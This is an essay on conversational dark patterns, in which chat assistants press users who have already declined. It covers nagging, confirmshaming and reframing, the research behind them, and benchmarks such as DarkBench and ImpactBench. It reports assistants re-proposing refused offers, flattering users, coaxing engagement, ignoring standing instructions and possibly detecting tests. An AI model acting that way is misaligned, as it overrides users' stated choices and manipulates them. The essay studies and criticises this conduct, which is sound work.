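# Conversational dark patterns: how chat assistants press users who have already said no

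## What dark patterns are and how chat assistants produce them

A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice against their intention or interest. The term comes from work on websites and apps, where the design is mostly buttons, boxes and menus, but a conversation can also steer people this way. Suppose a budgeting assistant suggests that a woman using its free version upgrade to the paid plan, and she says no. A few messages later it says that people who take their family's future seriously tend to choose the paid plan, and asks whether she is sure. She declines again. When she then asks about her electricity bill, it offers to switch on "Savings Guard", which is the paid plan under a new name at the same price.

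Asking her again after she has decided is nagging, the use of repeated requests or interruptions that wear down someone who has already made a choice. The remark about her family is confirmshaming, wording that makes refusal feel shameful, foolish or unkind. "Savings Guard" is reframing, which describes the same option in a new way so that it looks like a different choice. The budgeting tool is a chat assistant, a product in which a large language model answers in conversation and may also act through other software. A large language model is a program that generates text after learning from enormous quantities of it.

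### From trickery to effect

Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, proposed the name "dark patterns" in a blog post on 8 July 2010, while collecting examples for a talk. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) used it for design carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick users. He distinguished this from ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes. His first examples included budget airlines that added insurance to the basket unasked and mailing lists that required a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe.

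The original idea assumed that designers meant to trick users. That assumption has not held up well, and Brignull has loosened it. In the chapter *A primer on design industry terminology* of his later book, he concedes that some of these patterns are "just profitable accidents". For example, a writer explains a subscription's charges carelessly, revenue jumps, and the business comes to rely on the money without knowing why revenue rose. He also now prefers the term "deceptive pattern", or "deceptive or manipulative pattern" when he works with lawyers, because not all of the designs deceive anyone.

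Researchers also disagree on whether a dark pattern requires a designer who intends it. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from academic papers, regulators' reports and legislation. Eight of them involve designers who deploy the pattern intentionally. Four mention a benefit to the service, and four mention harm to users. The most common element, present in more than half, is that the design subverts what the user intended or preferred. The paper concludes that the field has a family of related concerns rather than a single definition, which seems right. Of these concerns, subverting the user's intentions or preferences matters most for a user who has already said no.

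Regulators mostly judge dark patterns by their effect. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024) states, "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent," though the state's regulations still treat a business's intent as one factor to consider. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act's *Recital 67* covers practices that distort people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

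There are decent reasons to judge a design by its effect rather than its maker's intent. A person who ends up paying for a plan she turned down has lost the same money whether a product manager planned it or a copywriter was careless. Intent is also hard to see from outside a company, and a test that depends on it rewards firms for not looking closely at what their designs do. A pure effect test could catch too much, because every successful advertisement affects somebody's choice, so California requires a "substantial" effect on autonomy or choice, and the European text requires a material one.

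To apply an effect test, researchers also need to know what the user wanted. On a shopping site they usually have to infer this, but when a user has declined, they have much less to infer. The woman with the budgeting assistant has stated her intention in writing twice, so anyone who reads the conversation can compare what happened next against it.

### What changes when the design is a sentence

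A designer draws a button, other people approve it, and nearly everyone who visits the page sees the same one, so an investigator can document it with a screenshot. A chat assistant generates its sentences during the conversation, and the next user may get different ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes language models as an adaptive layer in which manipulation can arise in real time and be tailored to the person. This makes evidence harder to collect. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, maps 37 patterns onto chat. It cautions that its test conversations show how a pattern can appear and are not reproducible outputs. One bad reply proves little about a product, so benchmarks such as DarkBench run many conversations across many models to measure how often such replies occur.

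People also respond differently to a sentence than to a pre-ticked box. Zinke-Wehlmann, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review of 28 studies, describes one by Alberts and colleagues in which participants complained of agents that were pushy, mothered them, played on their emotions or turned passive-aggressive. People probably feel some of the awkwardness of refusing a person when they refuse something that talks like one.

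If nobody wrote the sentence, the pressure in it must have come from somewhere, and there are several places where it can get in.

The earliest source of these patterns is the training data. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, which includes sales scripts, fundraising letters and follow-up emails that begin by asking whether the reader saw the last one. It learns to continue these as readily as any other text. Zinke-Wehlmann describes an experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which language models built websites from neutral instructions, and every site contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as a hidden opt-out or a cue meant to provoke fear of missing out. The experiment shows that a model can reproduce these techniques when no one has asked for them, but because it tested websites, it does not show that assistants press people in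 chat.

Developers then train the assistant on human ratings. Raters compare answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher, which strengthens whatever habits the raters tended to prefer, including ones nobody meant to encourage. A reply that ends with an eager suggestion may look helpful to a rater who sees it once, but not to a user who gets the same suggestion for the third time. Raters who judge single replies can't see that repetition.

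The system prompt is text that the operator, the company running the product, places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The operator might use it to tell the assistant to recommend the paid plan whenever someone asks about saving money, without specifying what to do after a refusal. A user who asks three questions about saving could then get three offers, although the operator never told the assistant to keep asking.

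The model does not retain the conversation between replies, so the software sends it the earlier messages as text each time. In a long exchange, the software may drop or condense the older parts, and a user's refusal can be lost. Products that carry notes from one session to the next can fail in a similar way. A note may record that the user "asked about the paid plan" but omit that she turned it down.

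The last place dark patterns can appear is the screen around the chat, in banners, notifications, suggested replies and default settings. Designers create these elements directly, so the older research on interface design applies. An assistant may accept a user's refusal while a banner above the chat repeats the offer all week.

### Designed, rewarded or accidental

These entry points lead to three sources of pressure, and the differences between them matter for what anyone can do about it.

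Some pressure is designed. The operator wants to sell an upgrade, writes the instruction or draws the banner, and gains when the user gives in. Some pressure is learned, because training or product testing favoured replies that had a certain result and pressure helped produce it. Other pressure is accidental. The model may imitate a sales email, or the software may lose the line in which the user said no. The repeated offer then annoys the customer and benefits nobody, including the company.

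*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive these patterns, defines them to include manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent", because training data, model architecture and deployment decisions are too opaque for an outsider to tell which it was. That is mostly true of a single conversation. An operator can learn more by changing the system prompt. If deleting a line stops the offers, that line was at least part of the cause. If the offers continue under quite different prompts, training becomes the more likely cause. Outsiders can compare products, and Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to underlying design choices, even where no designer chose the particular behaviour.

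The categories overlap. In the system prompt example above, the operator designed the offer but not the disregard for the refusal, so the pressure is partly designed and partly accidental. The mistake on Brignull's careless subscription page began as an accident, but it is hard to keep calling it one once a company notices that the page earns more and decides to leave it alone.

When training rewards pressure, a chat assistant can press users systematically without anyone having planned it, which makes it unclear who is to blame. The philosopher Robert Noggle discusses this problem in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). He imagines an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones raise engagement. It could easily settle on influences that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them.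 One could say that manipulation does not require intention, or that it does and so the algorithm cannot manipulate. Noggle expects many readers to dislike both answers. He also describes intermediate positions, and the most useful one for chat assistants faults designers who did not take enough care to keep the system from influencing people in manipulative ways. That would cover a company that trains its assistant to win upgrades and never checks what the assistant does after a user refuses.

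### Hidden influence and open pressure

Manipulation may not explain why every dark pattern is wrong. Nagging is a dark pattern, but under one of the most influential accounts of manipulation, it is not manipulative.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) classifies influence by how it affects a person's decision-making. Persuasion appeals to it openly, through arguments or incentives that the person can turn down. Coercion leaves the person able to think but removes every acceptable option except one. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a decision without the person noticing, so that the choice is no longer fully her own.

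They test this on someone who loves martinis and ought not to drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they are not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing and take it into account. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to find them, they are manipulating him, even though he would approve of the result. They conclude by the same reasoning that blatant guilt trips are not manipulation. A target who cannot resist is being coerced, and one who can resist but gives in anyway is acting for bad reasons.

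By this standard, only "Savings Guard" is manipulation, because it works best on a user who does not realise it is the plan she refused. Plain repetition and the budgeting assistant's remark about family do not meet the standard.

Noggle thinks this leaves out too much. His opening list of tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative includes nagging and guilt trips, and he points out that both are hard to overlook. Some philosophers reply that the influence can be visible so long as the intention behind it stays hidden. Noggle's counterexample is a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose intention is obvious. Defining manipulation as trickery, meaning that it induces some faulty belief or feeling, doesn't help much either. That definition covers guilt trips, which produce more guilt than the situation deserves, but not nagging, since a nagged parent need not believe or feel anything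 faulty.

Nagging does fit an account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, since each new request makes refusing more tiresome. But if pressure counts as manipulation, we need to explain what it has in common with trickery. Noggle proposes that both lead people into mistakes, with pressure getting them to act against their better judgement, though he grants that this may not convince everyone. His proposal fits the case of a user who gives in from tiredness and regrets it. It fits less well when a user sensibly decides that she would rather pay for the plan than hear about it every day, because the pressure has worked without leading her into any obvious mistake.

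In one of Noggle's cases, someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she does not want them. Noggle considers this too much influence but apparently not manipulation. A chat assistant does much the same when it politely returns to a rejected proposal with sound reasons each time. This can still be a dark pattern, because the definition depends on whether the steering goes against the user's intention, not on any theory of manipulation.

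Recognizing the pressure apparently doesn't reliably protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier research in which users who identified manipulative designs still reported that the designs influenced them. It also cites a similar gap between recognizing manipulative text from language models and resisting it. Self-reports are weak evidence of how large the influence was. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could also accept the finding and say that these users knowingly gave in to bad reasons, in which case the disagreement is largely about what "manipulation" means.

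Chat also blurs the line, because a message can be open in one respect and hidden in another. Susser and colleagues discuss the prompts that Uber sent to drivers who tried to log off, such as one telling them they were $10 away from earning $330. A driver can read the whole message but may not see that the target is arbitrary and is there because people find it hard to stop just short of a goal. Similarly, the woman with the budgeting assistant can see that it has asked her again, but not whether the operator told it to, training rewarded asking again, or the software lost her refusal.

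Disclosure is a much better remedy for hidden influence than for nagging. A label saying that "Savings Guard" is the paid plan would remove most of the name's influence, but a user who is being nagged already knows that the assistant is repeating a request they refused.

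## How interface patterns have been mapped onto chat

Researchers have extended the study of dark patterns to chat in two ways. Some take patterns already found on websites and in apps and work out what each would look like in a conversation. The resulting lists can include behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a chat assistant, so they don't show how common any pattern is. Others write prompts, send them to language models and count how many replies contain a pattern. This gives a rate, but only for behaviour that can occur in response to those prompts, and the best-known prompts give the user no opportunity to say no.

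### Carrying the old lists over

Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns from hundreds of existing taxonomies and dropped the ones that made no sense for a chatbot. They worked out how each of the others could appear in conversation, looked for examples in current products and sorted the resulting 37 patterns into five groups. The group on data and memory includes storing every message by default. The one on misleading information includes chatbots that pass for therapists, and the one on engagement includes "streaks" that reward people for logging in every day. Guilt and simulated affection come under false emotional connection. The group on money includes a companion app that sends a blurred picture only subscribers can open.

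Researchers who use this method will mostly find patterns that somebody has already named, and the older lists reflect the interests of the people who wrote them. Much of that work dealt with shopping sites, social networks and games, where a company usually gains something when the user gives in. It has no obvious counterpart to a writing assistant that keeps restoring a paragraph the user has cut, which benefits nobody. Researchers can still add new patterns, as Joshi and colleagues do with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users in order to please them, which they regard as new with chatbots.

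The entries closest to the pressure on the woman with the budgeting assistant are confirm-shaming, pressured selling and selective framing. Joshi and colleagues group confirm-shaming with agents that play on emotion. The chatbot can make users feel responsible for its pretended distress or bad about themselves. The remark about people who take their family's future seriously is aimed at how the woman sees herself. Pressured selling covers repeated incentives, limited-time offers and aggressive advertising for a more expensive version. Their example is a banner that keeps urging people to unlock premium features, which appears on the screen around the chat rather than in the conversation. Selective framing means emphasising some information and playing down the rest. Their examples concern one-sided answers and bias between social groups, so the entry would cover a flattering description of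 a plan she had refused, but probably not the new name.

The taxonomy has no separate entry for nagging. It includes repetition under pressured selling, which covers an assistant that keeps offering the paid plan. But it has no obvious place for an assistant that keeps suggesting new spending categories after a user has said she likes the old ones, because that assistant isn't selling anything.

What the user has already said can determine whether something is a dark pattern. Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a feng shui design, and both asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget. The researchers classify this as "privacy Zuckering", an older name for prompting people to share more than they meant to, although they grant that such questions can be helpful. An interior designer would ask the same things. It would be quite different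 if the user had said that she preferred not to describe her home and the assistant had asked again. The taxonomy sorts patterns mainly by what the chatbot does, so it can't easily separate those two cases.

Some entries on the list rest on press reports or published studies, some on the researchers' own illustrative test chats, and some on reasoning alone. Joshi and colleagues had no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, and they knew of no chatbot that had demanded payment to let people keep something they already had. They listed both patterns anyway, which is reasonable for a list of things to watch for.

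### Counting patterns in replies

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tried to supply a count. Their benchmark is a fixed set of 660 prompts in six categories, each with its own kind of failure:

- Brand bias: the model favours its own maker's products.
- User retention: it tries to create a sense of friendship with the user.
- Sycophancy: it bends the truth to agree with what the user believes.
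- Anthropomorphisation: it presents itself as a person, with experiences or feelings.
- Harmful generation: it produces dangerous or misleading material on request.
- Sneaking: it changes the meaning of a text that the user asked it to rephrase or summarise.

For each category, the researchers wrote a description and some prompts intended to draw out the behaviour. A language model then produced more prompts from those examples, and the researchers reviewed them and reworded some. They sent every prompt once to each of 14 models, with the randomness setting at zero so that others could repeat the test, and collected 9,240 replies. Three of the 14 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged every reply for every pattern.

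Kran and colleagues report dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average, and user retention in 77%. Those numbers match the judgements of GPT-4o, and the other two judges were less severe:

| Judge | Average of the six categories | User retention | Sneaking | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 49% | 49% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 73% | 66% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 77% | 79% | 13% |

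Three human annotators labelled 1,680 of the exchanges to check the judges. Where the annotators saw user retention, GPT-4o agreed in 95% of cases and Claude in 76%, so Claude probably missed some. On sneaking, all three judges agreed with the humans only moderately. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the measured rates of dark patterns, because every judge gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest overall rate and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B the highest.

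Models from the same company tended to score alike. Kran and colleagues attribute this to shared training data and methods, and suggest that a company's values and attitude to safety may also play a part. Because outsiders could not see how the companies had trained their models, they can't use the benchmark to distinguish between these explanations.

These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, which their makers have long since replaced. The benchmark's prompts were written to provoke dark patterns, so even at the time, the 48% figure did not measure how common such patterns were in ordinary chats. Later papers sometimes omit this qualification. *AI Watchdog*, for example, cites the benchmark as evidence that such behaviour is common.

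### Where nagging and confirmshaming went

The 77% for user retention comes from prompts in which the user asks for friendship or emotional support, so it doesn't measure nagging, although the category's name may suggest it. In one prompt, the user says that it has been a rough day and asks the model to chat for a while. In another, the user asks whether the model could talk to them every day, and Llama 3 70B replies that it would be delighted to. Claude 3 Opus also says that it enjoys such conversations, but declines to commit to daily ones.

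A program that tells lonely people it is delighted to be their friend gives them too much of something they want. There are good reasons to worry about that, but nagging is a different problem, because the assistant goes against what the user has said she wants. A model's score on user retention therefore doesn't show whether it will drop a suggestion once a user refuses it.

Kran and colleagues make the link to nagging in a table that compares their categories with 16 patterns from Brignull's list. They count four of the 16 as covered, three as partly covered and nine as not covered. Nagging is one of the four. They place it under user retention because drawing people into long, ingratiating conversations "can resemble nagging behaviors". Yet in their limitations section, they give nagging as an example of a pattern that might appear in other products, such as mobile apps that send notifications.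 The second description seems more accurate, and if so, the benchmark doesn't test nagging.

Kran and colleagues left confirmshaming out because it is hard to measure and because, they write, chatbots rarely use that kind of emotional manipulation, though they give no measurement to support "rarely". In their limitations section, they acknowledge that confirmshaming may be prevalent in models built to push subscriptions. The budgeting assistant is one such product. They could not systematically test such products because the operator's instructions to the model are private. The models they tested were not set up to sell anything, so it isn't surprising if those models seldom shame people for not buying.

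Sneaking and reframing both involve changing how something is described, but the sneaking prompts test changes to the user's own words. A typical prompt asks the model to correct the grammar of a strong opinion, such as a claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete, and the model fails if it softens the claim. "Savings Guard" is a new description of the company's offer, and none of the sneaking prompts contains an offer that a user has refused.

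### Why one reply is not enough

Each DarkBench test consists of one message and one reply, so it can't measure pressure after a refusal, which requires an offer, a refusal and at least one more reply. An assistant that mentions the paid plan only once gives the same first reply as one that goes on to mention it twenty times.

A tester can get round part of this by giving the model a prompt in which an assistant has already offered the plan and the user has declined, then having it write the next reply. This would catch an assistant that repeats the offer immediately or makes the user feel bad about refusing. It would miss one that repeats the offer five questions later, when the electricity bill comes up. It also wouldn't distinguish a single clumsy reminder from a habit, and the harm of nagging comes largely from repetition.

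The tester also has to decide which repetitions count. If the woman later asks for a feature that only the paid plan has, mentioning the plan again answers her question. Any measure of re-proposals, meaning declined suggestions made again in the same or other words, has to separate that case from one where nothing relevant has changed. The tester could run each conversation twice, once with a new fact that bears on the choice and once without it. A good assistant would raise the plan again only in the version with the new fact. An assistant that never raised it again in either version would score perfectly on a simple count of repetitions, even though it withheld something the user needed to know.

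### Tests with real and simulated conversations

Newer benchmarks test more than a single reply, and some use messages from real people. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots, with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Among other things, it forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Teasers and unrequested follow-up offers can fall under that rule. The researchers then searched WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, for opening messages to which ChatGPT had replied in a way that broke the code. The finished set has 969 opening messages, about a third exactly as users typed them and the rest rewritten by language models, with 3,147 checks for particular violations.

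Figures in this field go out of date quickly. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, and Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. Among other models released in September 2026, GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of more reasoning time on only one model, and it made almost no difference. These rates are not comparable with DarkBench's 48%, because the rules and prompts are different, so they are not evidence that dark patterns have declined. They are also higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers kept only checks that at least one older model had failed.

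To test longer exchanges, Huang and colleagues used 229 recorded conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT broke no rules in its first reply but broke one later. At each turn, the model under test receives the recorded conversation up to that point and writes its own reply, and the test then moves on to the user's next recorded message. The ranking of models largely carried over from the opening messages, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th out of 16, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often in the longer conversations. This suggests that opening replies are only a rough guide to later ones.

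However, the user's messages are recorded and don't respond to the tested model. If the model offers something, the user's next message still answers what ChatGPT wrote at the time, so it cannot refuse the new offer. A recorded user might turn down one of ChatGPT's own offers, and that refusal would then be part of the conversation given to the tested model. But none of the nine rules that Huang and colleagues score is specifically about repeating a refused offer. Someone could build a test for this from real refusals in the same collection, which would avoid having to guess how people say no.

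Another way to get longer conversations is to have a language model play the user and respond to whatever the assistant writes. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 criteria, about half of them behaviours that a model should show and the rest behaviours it should avoid. For each criterion they wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Running ten models through all of them produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. At chosen turns the simulated user had a set task, such as disputing the last answer or revealing an important fact, and otherwise it reacted to the conversation. A separate model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

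The models showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. In one of the worst results, they avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of conversations, which works out at one in 60 across three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. On a sample reviewed by several experts, the judge matched the majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that these are stress tests and that the failure rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also couldn't rule out that the models had detected the test.

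ImpactBench's six-turn conversations are long enough for a model to make an offer, be refused and return to it, but the pressure in them runs from the user to the model. The simulated users had instructions to persist and to change tactics when the model deflected a request. Experts rated a sample of the conversations for pressure, using a scale that took account of repeated requests, reframing and challenges to resistance, and found it significant or extreme in 70.9% of them. In one conversation, a simulated user weighing a job offer that meant moving away kept demanding a definite answer until GPT-5.6 Terra told them to turn the job down. In another, a student under deadline pressure pushed Claude Sonnet 5 until it wrote the whole essay.

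This is close to a test of nagging with the roles reversed. It can show whether a model keeps to a limit when someone pushes against it, which is different from whether the model accepts a limit the user has set. In the worked example and three case studies that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe, the user always wants more from the assistant and never turns down an offer. A simulated user may well decline something in one of the 4,854 scenarios, but the paper discusses no results about what a model does next.

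The same test setup could check for this with few changes. The simulated user could decline an offer at the second turn and change the subject, and the judge could look for the offer in the remaining replies. The model would also need operator instructions that give it a reason to make the offer. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues include such instructions only where a scenario calls for them. One of their sources, HumaneBench, is closer to the commercial case because it includes instructions to disregard principles meant to protect users. Even then, a six-turn test would miss cases where the model loses track of a refusal in a long history or between sessions.

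### Measuring what people do

ImpactBench scores transcripts and, despite its title, does not measure effects on humans. A reply that invites the user back, for example, may bring her back, annoy her or go unread. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their criteria proxies, although *AI Watchdog* describes the benchmark as extending evaluation to human outcomes.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* examined how people perceive and respond to these patterns, and *AI Watchdog* recorded whether they followed the assistant's advice. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and did research for a work presentation with an assistant scripted to use dark patterns from every DarkBench category except user retention. Participants without any protective tool followed 71.7% of the recommendations that carried a dark pattern. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative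 turn. Participants flagged sycophancy least often, in 4% of cases, and their compliance was highest when it was present, at 77%.

The 71.7% figure is hard to interpret by itself because every group encountered the scripted patterns in both tasks, so the experiment has no comparison with an assistant that gave the same recommendations plainly. People ask for travel advice because they intend to use some of it, and many of these participants might have accepted the suggestion anyway. The compliance measure also treats a decline as the result, whereas a study of nagging would have to start from the decline and follow the participant through the next several requests.

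## Nagging: when asking again becomes pressure

Researchers who study websites and apps defined nagging before chat assistants were widely used. They describe it as a small diversion from what the user was trying to do, which may continue over one or more interactions. One of their examples is an Instagram dialog box that asks people to turn on notifications and offers two buttons, "OK" and "Not Now". Someone who never wants notifications can only postpone the request, so the app can ask again next week without contradicting the user's answer.

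Under this definition, a pop-up can count as nagging the first time it appears, before the user has refused anything, because it interrupts. For someone who has already said no, the later requests matter more than the first interruption.

Users in the Instagram example had only two buttons, whereas a chat user can type "never". But software can store a button press as a setting, while a typed "never" is only more text in the conversation unless the model or the software acts on it. The request also looks milder in chat because it is usually a line at the end of a useful answer. The user can read past it in a second, so a single instance hardly seems worth complaining about.

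### What happened when people declined a data-protection plan

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) studied what people did after first refusing an offer. They surveyed American adults about privacy and then offered them a plan that would protect their data and guard against identity theft. Participants thought the plan was real until the researchers told them the truth at the end. Each person saw one of three versions of the offer, assigned at random.

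The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the accept button included the word "recommended", and the other button led to more options instead of a refusal. To refuse, people then had to choose a statement that they did not want to protect their data and give a reason. The aggressive version began the same way, but anyone who kept refusing had to wait for a timer on each screen of information about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question about whether they were sure.

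The acceptance rates appear in slides by Strahilevitz that California's privacy regulator, CPPA (2022), published:

| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The last column matters because some people abandoned the survey to escape the aggressive version, roughly one in eight judging by the gap between 42% and 37%. Even if all of them would have refused, the aggressive version still got more than three times as many acceptances as the plain one.

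The rise from the mild to the aggressive version may not be due to repeated requests alone. The aggressive version also added delays, alarming information and a trick question, any of which could have raised the figure. In a further experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that trick questions and obstruction, which means making it laborious to refuse, were among the most effective patterns they tried, so a good part of the increase may have little to do with repetition. Comparing the control and mild versions doesn't isolate repetition either, because the mild version changed the wording as well as the number of clicks. To measure repetition alone, a researcher would have to show the same plain screen again to people who had declined, with the same two buttons and no delay, and count how many changed their answer.

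The experiment also packed its requests into a few minutes, while a chat assistant can spread them over weeks. In that time, people might stop noticing the offer, or they might give in one evening when they are tired. The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash among participants, but the mild one did not. An offer at the end of a helpful answer is closer to the mild version, so customers' annoyance may not be enough to make a company stop repeating it.

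### What counts as a no

Users can refuse a chat assistant in many ways, including some they wouldn't call refusing, whereas on a screen the designer decides what a refusal looks like. The assistant has to work out how much each refusal covers and how long it lasts. The answers in this table are judgements about what people usually mean, not research findings.

| What the user does | What it should cover | How long it should hold |
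|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | The option under any name, and close variants of it | Across conversations, until something relevant changes |
| Says "not now" | The option | Until the time or event she mentions, or else at least for the rest of the conversation |
| Ignores the offer | That offer at first, and offers of that kind if she keeps ignoring them | For the rest of the task, and longer as the ignored offers add up |
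| Changes the subject | The offer, and the topic too if it is a sensitive one | Until she returns to it |
| Gives a standing instruction | Everything of the kind she describes | Until she withdraws it |

How much an outright refusal rules out depends on the reason for it. If the woman with the budgeting assistant says she never pays for apps, she has ruled out every plan the company sells. If she says the plan is too expensive, she might still accept a cheaper one. Often she will give no reason, and the assistant shouldn't demand one. The mild version in the data-protection experiment made people justify their refusal, which is itself a form of pressure. If she gives no reason, the assistant can assume she has refused this plan and anything much like it.

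"Not now" means more when a user types it than when she clicks it because the only other option is "OK". She could have typed "no", so it is fair to take her at her word. If she says she can't think about it until she has been paid, asking once after payday follows her suggestion. But plenty of people say "maybe later" to be polite, even to machines, so a second "not now" is probably a no.

Users often respond to a chat assistant's offers with silence, which is harder to interpret than a refusal. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, along with interviews and conversations with companion apps. It describes a common pattern in which a chatbot praises the request, answers it and then offers something more, such as further ways to cook potatoes. A user who just asks her next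 question has ignored the offer. If she does this once, it tells the assistant very little, because she may not have read to the end or may come back to the offer later.

If a user ignores ten of an assistant's offers in a row, she very likely doesn't want them. Each offer may be for something different, so a researcher who counted repetitions of the same suggestion would find none, even though the assistant keeps making offers. Hiniker and colleagues call this "endlessly coaxing" and class it as a deceptive pattern, noting that longer conversations benefit companies that sell advertising or charge for more messages. That gives some companies a motive, but it doesn't show why a particular assistant does it. An assistant should treat each ignored offer as further evidence that the user doesn't want more, even if its next offer would be for something new.

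A change of subject is stronger evidence of a refusal than silence is, especially on personal matters. Suppose an assistant suggests that a man talk to his brother about a family quarrel, and he replies by asking how long to roast a chicken. Between people, this is an ordinary, fairly polite way to refuse to discuss something. The assistant should answer the question about the chicken and not bring up the brother again unless the man does.

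A standing instruction is the clearest of these refusals, but an assistant may still not follow it. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the verbal habits of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Users can write rules in a file that the software passes to the model. Some filled theirs with rules against the word "load-bearing", which the model had begun to use for almost everything, and reported that it kept using the word. Claude Code can also add a line to a programmer's saved changes naming Claude as co-author. Several users reported that after they turned this feature off in the settings, the model wrote the line itself. These complaints come from bug reports, so they show that standing instructions can fail but not how often.

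Anthropic has written a much more precise rule for cases where the assistant refuses the user. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the instructions for two versions of the Claude Fable model. Under the newer instructions, once Claude has refused to reproduce song lyrics, it "keeps declining narrower or reworded versions" of the request for the rest of the conversation. The rule specifies what the refusal covers and how long it lasts. Users who turn down a suggestion would benefit from a rule that specifies the same things for their refusals.

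Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for another Claude model, contain no such rule for suggestions a user has refused. They do tell Claude to accept it when someone wants to end the conversation, and to avoid being repetitive about its own views. Legal exposure may explain the difference. Willison doubts it is a coincidence that the lyrics rule appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Companies are rarely sued because an assistant offered a backup twice, although the European Union's Digital Services Act singles out repeated requests for a choice someone has already made.

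### When it is fair to ask again

An assistant that never returned to a refused suggestion would sometimes fail its user badly. The aim is to prevent unwarranted re-proposals, meaning those made although nothing relevant to the choice has changed since the user declined. Asking again is fair in four situations:

- New information: the assistant has learned something that bears on the choice and that the user did not know when she declined.
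- Changed circumstances: her situation has altered in a way that affects her reasons.
- A serious risk she may not have seen: the harm would be grave or hard to undo, and nothing she has written suggests that she knows about it.
- An invitation: she asked for a reminder, or she has now asked a question to which the suggestion is the answer.

In each case the assistant should be able to explain in a sentence why it is asking again, for example, "You turned this down because it didn't work with your bank, and now it does." "Just checking whether you've had a chance to think about it" doesn't meet this standard because it gives no reason.

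The test treats risks differently from offers because a user can't ask about a danger she has never heard of. Once the woman with the budgeting assistant has heard about the paid plan, she can ask for it whenever she likes, so she loses almost nothing if the assistant never mentions it again.

A company can abuse the test by manufacturing new information, for example by announcing a discount every Friday. The information therefore has to matter to her reasons for declining. If she refused because of the price, the assistant can reasonably mention a lower price once. If she refused because she doesn't need the features, the discount is irrelevant. A deadline that the company set itself shouldn't count as a change in her circumstances either.

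With that restriction, subscription offers are fairly easy to judge. After a user declines the paid plan, the assistant shouldn't bring it up again when they ask about an electricity bill, but it may if they ask to connect a second bank account and only the paid plan allows that.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete an old project folder and declines its offer to make a copy first. The assistant should delete the folder. But if it notices beforehand that the folder also holds what looks like the only copy of her tax records, it should stop and ask, because it has new information about something she can't easily undo. If she asks it to delete a different folder the following week, one new offer is reasonable because she is making a separate decision about other files, unless she has told it to stop offering backups.

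The assistant may be able to avoid the question by moving the files to a recycle bin, as most computers already do. It should tell her this, because she may want the files gone for good. Making a secret copy would be worse than nagging, because it would override her refusal without giving her the chance to repeat it.

An assistant should give some health warnings even to a user who has asked for none. Suppose a man says at the start of a conversation that he doesn't want health warnings. Later he mentions that he takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks how much ibuprofen to take for his back. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. His instruction covers the routine advice to see a doctor, which he has presumably read many times, but he almost certainly didn't mean it to cover a specific danger that neither of them had mentioned. The assistant should explain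 the risk plainly and suggest that he ask a pharmacist about a different painkiller.

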